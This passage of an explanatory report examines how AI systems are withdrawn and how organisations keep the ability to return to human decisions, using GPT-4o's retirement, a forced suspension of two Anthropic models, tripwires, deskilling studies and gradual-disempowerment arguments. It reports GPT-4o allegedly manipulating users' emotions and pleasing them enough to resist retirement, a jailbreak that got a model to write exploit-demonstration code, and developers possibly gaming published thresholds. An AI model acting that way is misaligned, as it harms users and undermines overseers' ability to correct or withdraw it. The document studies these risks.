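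The 0.1% figure partly reflects OpenAI's choices. GPT-5 had become the default, free users could not select GPT-4o, and ChatGPT sometimes switched sensitive conversations to another model. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be 500,000 people. Still, six months with a better replacement seems to have made the withdrawal much easier. Institutions could do the same with a system that causes slow harm, giving people an alternative and time to move before withdrawing it.

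The drawback is that any harm continues in the meantime. ITHome reports that seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions during long conversations. Developers building their own products on OpenAI's models could keep using some versions of GPT-4o after February. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for that access, 17 months after OpenAI first tried to remove the model from ChatGPT.

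Some critics saw the protests as a sign of danger. VentureBeat describes one critic's argument that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher with the same concern. If they are right, a system could become harder to withdraw without planning to, simply because its developer trained it to please users. But people also protest when a company takes away something useful, so the protests alone can't show which kind of loss this was. The posts Lai examined contain evidence of both.

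### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night the US government had forced it to withdraw both. The two share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

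The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had *jailbroken* Fable, meaning they had bypassed some of its safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials.

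At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone late that night (Fortune, 2026).

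Anthropic disputed the evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government gave outsiders little to compare it with. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no review by other departments and said none was required.

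The government's legal authority was uncertain too. The order treated remote use of a model as an export, but official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had concluded that remote access to software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic complied anyway, although it had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Bove adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to avoid a long dispute.

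The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests, so some disruption to users continued. Other users had lost a tool without warning, and one customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models.

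The case shows that a government can halt a widely available AI model within hours, on disputed evidence. But customers had used these models for only three days, and Anthropic's older models remained available. If thousands of offices had dismissed staff because of Fable, the same order would have been much harder to give. Officials could also cite a specific fault, and engineers could test whether the new filter blocked it. With slow harm there may be no single fault to repair, so it would be less clear when the system could safely return.

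Some of the smaller steps would transfer better to slow harm. OpenAI changed the model's instructions before it restored the old version, and the government let selected organisations use Mythos before it lifted all the controls. An agency worried about slow harm could likewise stop new offices from adopting its system, or return one kind of claim to caseworkers. These steps are less disruptive than a full stop, so weaker evidence would justify them.

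### Deciding in advance when to stop

A *tripwire* is a measurable condition, set in advance, that triggers a specified action such as a pause. Like an expiring approval, it stops the system unless someone decides to let it continue, but it depends on what the system is doing rather than on a date.

One way to choose a threshold is to find the point where the harm starts to cost more than the pause. Suppose the invented benefits office could replace its system with 100 temporary caseworkers. At $200 a day each for 21 working days, they would cost $420,000 a month. As before, each wrong refusal costs $3,500 in total, $500 to the office and $3,000 to the claimant. If the caseworkers would get 2% of claims wrong, as the system did at first, a pause breaks even when the system makes 120 more wrong refusals a month than they would. With 10,000 claims a month, that is an error rate of 3.2%.

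If the office counted only its own $500, it would not pause the system until extra errors reached 840 a month, an error rate of 10.4%. With the error rate rising by 0.05 percentage points a month, it would reach 3.2% after two years and 10.4% after 14. The choice of which costs to count therefore largely determines when the office pauses the system.

The threshold also has to allow for delay. If the office needs six months to hire and train the caseworkers, errors will rise by another 0.3 points in that time, so it should start hiring when the error rate reaches 2.9%. The error rate in a single monthly sample of 1,000 claims could exceed 2.9% by chance, and each month of an unnecessary pause would cost $420,000. Using a six-month average would make such false alarms very rare, but the average would cross the threshold in month 21 instead of month 18.

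Someone needs the power to waive a tripwire, because a sampling error could trigger it. The managers whose budget would pay for the caseworkers are a poor choice. The office could give the power to an official outside the benefits service, who would have to publish a reason and renew the waiver every month. At 3.2%, each month's waiver would mean another 120 wrong refusals, for which the official would be publicly responsible.

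### How tripwires fail

Stock exchanges have tested tripwires more thoroughly than AI developers have. US exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. Because the threshold was set in advance, nobody had to decide during the panic whether the fall was serious enough to halt trading.

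This rule has a shifting baseline, so it would miss a slower fall. Share prices could drop by 6% a day for ten days, a total of 46%, without triggering it.

China's stock market circuit breaker shows how a badly set threshold can fail. In January 2016 the country's exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on the rule's first day and again on its fourth. Critics argued that the limits were too close together and that traders rushed to sell before the exchange could shut them out. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. That may have been right, but the next regulator to defend an unpopular threshold will have a harder time because critics can cite China's.

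AI developers have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and at least one threshold has led to action. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic acted on incomplete evidence, as a tripwire should prompt a developer to do. But it had promised to add protections to a model it was about to sell, which is a much easier promise to keep than one to withdraw a model that customers already depend on.

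The dispute over Fable began without any agreed threshold. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. For the most severe class, the company would begin countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak already doing devastating damage to power grids or banks. Countermeasures that begin at that point can limit further damage but can't prevent the first attack. Anthropic is drafting the scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, some of which sell AI models themselves and so have a reason to prefer low scores.

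A government could set the threshold instead. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer knows them in advance. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that administration officials reportedly finished a framework for advanced models in early August 2026 and declined to release it. If the framework contains thresholds, the public can't tell whether anyone has waived them.

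Publishing a threshold makes it easier to game. A developer could train a model to score just below the limit on the published test without making it any safer. In the invented office, managers could send the hardest claims to caseworkers during the weeks when staff take the sample, or reclassify some wrong refusals as matters of judgement. The office could make this harder by having outsiders choose the sample and define an error before they see the results. It could also publish the limit but keep some test cases secret.

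Vague commitments are even easier to evade. Altman promised "plenty of notice" without specifying how many days, and OpenAI eventually gave users 15. Some users felt betrayed, but nobody could prove that the company had broken its word, as they could have if Altman had promised 90 days.

People may also press to abandon a tripwire because an honest calculation favors doing so. Suppose the national agency decides in year two to stop its system if the probability of harm rises above 24%, because stopping would cost $24 million and could prevent $100 million of harm. In year three the probability reaches 35% and triggers the tripwire. If the cost of stopping has meanwhile risen to $38 million, it exceeds the expected benefit of $35 million, and a manager who asked for a waiver would have the better argument. The agency can expect people to respect its tripwire only if it has also paid to keep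 the cost of stopping near $24 million.

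## Restoring human decision-making

Switching off an AI system does not by itself put people back in charge of the work. The invented benefits office could return to its earlier software, perhaps within a day if it had kept a copy. But it would still lack the caseworkers' skills and the organisation that let them decide 10,000 claims a month, and claimants would still be without whatever the system had wrongly taken from them.

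Skills return through practice or training, which can take months. The office also needs supervisors, training courses, written procedures and a wage budget, which it may have been spending on the AI contract for years. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a civilisation could recover from a collapse without reproducing today's institutions. An office could likewise return to human decisions with different teams and procedures.

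The office may not know whom it has harmed. If errors rose slowly for 27 months, the office would find only about 190 of the 1,890 extra wrong decisions through its monthly sample. To find the other 1,700, it needs people who can decide claims, so it has to restore that skill before it can repair the harm. Paying people back can then take years, as it did after Robodebt.

### How the option to return disappears

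Suppose the office needs at least 60 capable caseworkers before it can go back to deciding claims by hand. Fifty would decide the most urgent half of the claims, and the other ten would spend six months training 40 newcomers. By then, 30,000 of the less urgent claims would be waiting, but the office would have 100 caseworkers again.

While the AI system decides the claims, the caseworkers do other jobs in the office. Each year 15% of them leave, and the office does not replace them.

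| End of year | Caseworkers left | Still capable, if 5% of those who stay also lose the skill each year | Claims decided on time each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 85 | 81 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 72 | 65 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 61 | 53 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 52 | 43 | 10,000 |

In the fourth year, the number of caseworkers falls below 60 and the office loses the option to return to human decision-making. With 52 caseworkers, it would have only two free to teach after covering the urgent claims, enough for eight newcomers at a time. It would have to borrow staff from elsewhere or let urgent claims wait.

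Claimants would notice nothing, because the system would still decide every claim on time. Managers would see a wage bill about $2.4 million a year lower than at the start. An organization can lose the option of returning to human decision-making without ever discussing it, although that loss is partly why stopping a system becomes more expensive each year.

If people also lose the skill through disuse, the option disappears in the third year. The 5% rate is invented, and the evidence on real skill loss is mixed.

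### Two companies that brought people back

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls, but the staff's union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs and offered to let the staff keep them. It could reverse the decision easily because only a few weeks had passed and the same people could continue the same work.

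In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person, but it did not restore its earlier organisation, and the AI assistant still handled most enquiries.

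Human decision-making is fairly easy to restore in customer service. New staff can learn the work in weeks, and customers complain when it goes badly. A benefits office would need longer to train its staff, and many wrongly refused claimants would never realise the mistake.

### Whether experienced people lose their skills

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marked suspected growths on the screen, and the centres used it on some days but not others.

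The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Chance alone would rarely produce a 6-point drop, but the true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

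Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. It was largest at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck.

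The result is harder to interpret because doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had achieved before the tool was introduced. In earlier randomised trials, such tools had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, detection with AI should have gone up. A change in workload or patients could have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because they compared it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

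Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost any skill. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who questions whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. If the doctors had stopped concentrating, they might recover in days, but if they had forgotten how to recognise a growth, they would need retraining.

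A Norwegian trial supports the more hopeful reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, differences that chance could easily explain. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The gain from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

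Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. But the trial could have missed a modest decline, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase. They had also gained more than a year of general experience by then, which could have hidden a loss.

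Few other studies have tested the question directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study. This evidence gives little reason to expect that experienced caseworkers in the invented office would forget their work within months, but it does not show what happens after three or four years without practice.

### Learning a skill with AI

To keep 60 capable caseworkers, the office would have to replace the nine who leave each year. Recruits would be learning work that an AI system already does, so the office also needs to know whether people can learn a skill properly with AI available.

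Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at Anthropic with 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. They had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need for checking an AI system's work.

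Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who let it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions. Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz taken straight after the task may not predict skill months later.

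Other experiments have had mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems. Those who had started with an AI assistant did worse and gave up more readily once they had to work alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite result. Among 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had asked it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

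In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better than those who had learned without it, but the study compared only six doctors.

None of these experiments followed people for years, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that worse performance just after using AI does not prove a lasting loss of skill. Asking AI for explanations seems to do less harm than asking it for answers, which is the most useful finding for an office that trains recruits. The office could give recruits a version of its system that explains the eligibility rules but does not suggest a decision.

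### When a whole society learns less

An office that loses its skills can hire people who learned them elsewhere, unless the whole profession has lost them too. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how that could happen.

In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which people share, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor has to understand diseases as well as the patient's symptoms. When people work to understand their own cases, they also add a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a rare fault and posts the solution online. They don't consider this benefit to others when deciding how hard to work. If an AI system gives them accurate advice about the case, they work less and add less to general knowledge.

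General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear. In simplified notation, the model describes this as:

X_{t+1} = 1 ÷ (D + 1 ÷ (X_t + L_t))

Here X_t is the stock of general knowledge in period t, measured by how precisely people know the relevant facts. L_t is how much everyone's learning adds to it, and D is how much the world changes before the next period.

Suppose D is 0.1, and the stock X and learning L are both 5. Next period's stock is then 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1), which is 5 again, so learning replaces the knowledge that goes out of date. If AI halves learning to 2.5, the stock falls to 4.3 in the next period and would eventually settle at 3.9 if learning stayed at 2.5. But in the model, people gain less from studying their own cases when general knowledge is poorer, so they reduce their effort again and the stock falls further.

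If a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces learning by less than 4%, this decline stops and the stock of general knowledge settles at a lower level. If learning responds more strongly, the model has a tipping point below which the stock keeps shrinking towards zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Beyond a certain accuracy, the stock shrinks to zero wherever it starts, and even excellent advice about a particular case becomes useless, because the model assumes that such advice has no value without general knowledge.

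Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off in this model, because better decisions today outweigh the lost learning. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a resulting policy in which governments would temporarily suspend AI systems that give such personal advice, to let general knowledge recover, and then permanently limit their accuracy. In a benefits office, that limit would mean refusing some people money they are owed so that caseworkers keep learning. Sharing knowledge more widely always helps in the model and does not have this drawback.

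The main version of the model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already untrue in some sciences. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge can still fall a long way, but no longer to zero. Compulsory training, as in medicine, also makes a collapse less likely because people cannot cut their learning so sharply. Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell after ChatGPT appeared. This supports the claim that people share less when they can ask an AI, but not the prediction of a collapse.

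Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same. Real societies have older, experienced people who maintain knowledge and pass it on, and who would not stop because AI had made their decisions easier. Robbins argues that even a few of them would keep the stock of knowledge above zero. The objection is good, but it depends on someone employing these people, and in the invented office they are the caseworkers, 15% of whom leave each year.

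### Keeping the ability to return

*Fallback capacity* means the staff, skills, records and tools needed to do the work without the AI system. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. They say restoring it would require keeping human expertise, institutional knowledge and the arrangements through which people deliberate. The best way to keep these is still uncertain. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

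Airlines have the longest experience of practising without automation. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. Flying by hand adds little to an airline's wage bill, since the pilots are already on board, but it increases their workload.

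In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that hand flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Deciding a benefits claim is almost entirely thinking, so caseworkers may need more practice than the pilots' hand control suggests.

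If 60 caseworkers shared the hypothetical office's monthly sample, each would practise on about 17 claims a month. The Polish study suggests this may not be enough. After the AI tool was introduced, doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, but their unaided detection rate fell. Either regular unaided work did not protect their skills, or something other than AI caused the drop.

People may also use AI when they are supposed to be practising without it. In the first trial run of their programming experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. They solved the problem by moving to another recruitment service and recording everyone's screen. An office could prevent this by disabling the system for the claims meant for practice.

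The office would need to keep each claimant's evidence, the rules in force at the time and the version of the system that made the decision. Storage is cheap, but keeping personal files for longer increases the damage if someone steals them, and privacy law limits how long an office may hold them. Written records also miss things that experienced caseworkers know, such as which local employers issue confusing payslips.

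The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro needed both records and experienced people in 2019, when a cyberattack disabled its computers. Workers ran machines by hand with paper instructions, and some long-retired employees came back to help. The company refused to pay the attackers and restored its data from backups, but the attack still cost it tens of millions of dollars. Norsk Hydro had to return suddenly to older ways of working, as an organization that lost an AI system would.

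Rehearsing a shutdown can reveal what is missing before an emergency. Google has deliberately disabled parts of its operations in regular exercises since 2006. Kripa Krishnan, who ran them, described one in which a data centre had to buy more fuel for its backup generators. Staff did not know that the company had an emergency spending procedure, and found someone willing to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card. Testing the generators would not have revealed that staff were unaware of the procedure. Such accounts show that rehearsals find faults, but not how much better an organisation copes afterwards.

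In a one-day rehearsal at the invented office, 60 caseworkers would decide about 60% of that day's claims, and about 190 claims would wait until the system was back on. A rehearsal should also measure how many of the decisions are right, because the office can't judge this from how well caseworkers do with the system's help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people consistently did better while using AI than they did without it afterwards.

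| Measure in the invented office | Work involved | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Practice without AI | 60 people share the monthly sample | None, since the office already pays for the sample |
| Replacing people who leave | Nine recruits train for six months with two teachers | About $280,000 |
| Rehearsed shutdowns | 60 people leave their other work for four days | $48,000, and 760 claims decided late |
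| Retained records | Staff keep files, rules and system versions | Small, apart from the privacy risk |

These measures would cost about $325,000 a year, assuming the 60 people do useful work the rest of the time. Without them, the office might need six months to find and train staff before it could stop a faulty system. If the system was making 120 extra wrong refusals a month, at a total cost of $3,500 each, the delay would cost about $2.5 million. If the measures prevented that entire loss, they would be worth paying for if the chance of needing them in a given year was at least 13%. If they prevented only half of it, the chance would have to be at least 26%.

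An office that counted only its own $500 per refusal would need a chance of about 90%, even if the measures worked perfectly. Few offices would keep fallback capacity on that basis, so a regulator has a reason to require it. These figures leave out faults worse than a slow rise in errors, and a single severe fault could justify the whole expense.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without regret. Accountants no longer add long columns of figures by hand, because calculators are cheap, reliable and easy to replace. Caseworkers in the hypothetical office could safely forget how to calculate a payment by hand if an ordinary program can do it and is easy to check. But they would still need to recognise when irregular earnings make the system's figure wrong.

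Colonoscopy is a harder case. Suppose the AI tool raises detection by the eight percentage points found in randomised trials, but doctors' own detection rate without it falls by six points. If the tool fails on one day in a hundred, the lost skill lowers average detection by only 0.06 points. On these assumptions, patients are far better off overall and a hospital should accept the loss. The calculation changes if the tool gradually becomes less accurate, perhaps because it is used on a kind of patient that was rare in its training data. Doctors who could no longer find growths by themselves would have trouble noticing the decline.

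A skill is most worth keeping when people need it to judge whether the AI system still works, or when they would need it sooner than they could relearn it. Another group may be able to maintain the skill for them. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in the late 1990s because satellite positioning was easier and more accurate. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern that a cyberattack could disable satellite navigation. Merchant ships' officers had continued to learn the method, so the academy could restore it with a few hours of teaching.

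## Public opposition as a check

An office is more likely to keep enough caseworkers to manage without its AI system if a regulator requires it, and a regulator is more likely to do so if the public cares. Claimants, workers, voters and journalists have no say in how the office runs, but they can complain, strike, protest or vote for someone else. Researchers disagree about whether these groups would act in time to correct a slow harm.

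### Whether gradual scenarios leave out resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual catastrophe treat people as onlookers. He examines the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, which both rely on feedback, where the effects of a change influence the change itself. In his reading, they include only feedback that makes the harm worse, as when a company profits from AI, lobbies for weaker rules and then profits more. They leave out feedback that resists the harm, as when layoffs cause a strike that slows further layoffs.

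Jedlička starts from the fact that people respond to what they believe is happening. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, people's reactions to AI will depend partly on what they think it is doing to them. Shared beliefs can give people a common goal and someone to blame, and once they organise, they can change how firms and governments use AI.

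His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He thinks skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, which would make a permanent loss of human influence everywhere less likely.

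People might even act before the most advanced AI exists. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point when the expectation of such AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect its development.

The critique is right that the earlier scenarios contain little about conflict, but it overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolution, as well as "cultural antibodies", the wariness that societies slowly develop towards things like spam and online propaganda. They doubt that these defences will be strong or fast enough, so the disagreement is about how well resistance works.

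The historical evidence does not settle that disagreement in Jedlička's favour. He accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. People can also mobilise in favour of AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry, and users have already protested against OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, a system they valued.

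Jedlička does not say when resistance would succeed, but he cites research that helps explain why this is hard to predict. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that small differences between people can decide whether a protest spreads. Suppose the invented benefits office has wrongly refused 100 people. One would protest alone, a second would join one protester, a third would join two, and so on, until the last would join 99. All 100 would end up protesting. If the second person instead waits for two others, the protest stops at one, even though a survey would show almost no difference between the two groups.

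### Whether slow adoption leaves time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect institutions to have decades to respond. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products with them, and the slower process of people and organisations adopting those products and adapting to them. A better model can reach millions of users in a day, but a hospital that wants to rely on it still has to retrain its staff and change its procedures.

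Electric factories took about 40 years to develop fully, as Narayanan (2026) recalls in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote lecture to AI researchers. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around machines that no longer needed a central engine, which also required them to train and hire workers differently.

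*AI as Normal Technology* attributes AI's benefits and harms to its use, so every stage of adoption gives people a chance to intervene. The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), makes this explicit. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit in the follow-up that they should have been clearer about diffuse harms. Their original essay recommended resilience, the ability to respond quickly to unforeseen harms, mainly as a defence against catastrophes, but they now say it matters for diffuse harms too.

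Their position has since shifted further. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that builds better AI. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional change". The 2025 essay had said that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. The two statements are compatible because adapting to AI is a different task from controlling it, but under the later one institutions have much more to do in the time available.

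Others doubt there will be so much time. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which also sets out Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations, members of the group say they expect AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating once it automates AI research.

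Early surveys suggest that workplaces are adopting AI slowly. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026) reports that 38% of employees told Gallup in late 2025 that their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same share as three months earlier. In another survey, 80% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity or employment. Both surveys came before the more capable models of mid-2026, so they are weak evidence about the next few years.

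Slow adoption also has a drawback as a safeguard. An office that takes ten years to hand over its decisions has ten years to reconsider, but little reason to do so in any single month. The extra time helps only if someone is measuring the change or has to renew the arrangement. Narayanan sees a version of this danger in his own work, and warned in the keynote that treating AI agents as black boxes would lead people to "gradually give up control over time".

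### Why opposition could lose its force

Kulveit and colleagues, writing before Jedlička, anticipated the objection that people would notice the problem and stop it. They answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Suppose voters win a law that protects human jobs. Companies that would profit from replacing workers have a reason to lobby against the law and advertise the benefits of automation. If AI makes those companies richer, they can spend more on both, and each success makes them richer still.

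They also think that people's usual ways of applying pressure would weaken as institutions came to need people less. The invented benefits office shows how a strike could lose its force. In the first stage, when caseworkers decide every claim, a strike leaves 10,000 claims a month undecided. In the last stage, when staff only spot-check the system's decisions, a strike stops 200 checks and every claimant still gets an answer. The staff still have the right to strike, but management has little reason to negotiate.

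A boycott works similarly, by threatening a company with the loss of customers' money. That threat would weaken if people's incomes made up a smaller share of the economy. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would lose less by ignoring citizens who withheld their labour or taxes. AI surveillance might also let the government predict a protest and stop it before many people gathered.

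Elections could continue while their influence declined. Politicians might depend on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even how to interpret existing law. Voters could replace the politicians, but the new ones would consult similar systems.

Kulveit and colleagues think state payments might backfire by leaving people more dependent on the state, and that other remedies could backfire too. A government that regulates AI-made news to protect its citizens gains power over what they hear. If citizens get more direct power over the government, anyone who can use AI to change public opinion also gains influence over it.

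This argument is most convincing for strikes, whose force depends on the work that people withhold. It is less convincing for votes, which have legal force whether or not the voter has a job. The argument also applies mainly to a later period, when employers and governments need people less. Until then, the public could use its leverage to win protections that would be hard to remove afterwards, such as a legal minimum number of trained caseworkers. Opposition in the next few years may therefore matter more than larger protests later.

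### Institutions that were weak before AI

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that present institutions serve people fairly well. Some critics think this is too generous, and that institutions were already losing the ability to notice and correct mistakes. If so, AI would arrive in a society with weak defences, and people would delegate to it sooner.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared the outcomes of 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with the preferences of average citizens, richer citizens and organised interest groups. When average citizens disagreed with the rich or with organised interests, they generally lost. They still often got the policies they wanted, because richer people frequently wanted the same ones. A lack of influence can therefore go unnoticed as long as those in charge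 happen to agree with the public.

Education offers an example of a slow harm that was hard to see. Between 2012 and 2015, the United States loosened the rules that held schools accountable for test results. Thomas Kane, a Harvard education researcher, says that pupils' progress began to decline after policymakers "switched off the early warning system", well before the pandemic. Parents see how their own child is doing, but they can't easily compare this year's pupils with those of ten years ago.

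The National Center for Education Statistics found that the share of American adults at the lowest reading levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. A person who struggles to follow a long document will find it harder to spot a mistake in a letter refusing them benefits. AI chatbots became popular only at the end of that period, so they can't have caused most of the change.

These findings come from one country and do not show that opposition is useless there, but they do affect the choice of baseline. Someone who measures human influence against its 2025 level would count a return to that level as a full recovery, even if the public had lost much of its ability to correct institutions by 2025.

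### Where the predictions differ

| View | What should happen to opposition | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| AI provokes its own resistance | It grows as AI spreads, differs between countries and may erupt suddenly | People in many countries lose jobs and authority with little organised resistance |
| Slow adoption leaves time | Institutions set limits before most organisations depend on AI | Organisations hand over high-stakes decisions within a few years, before rules change |
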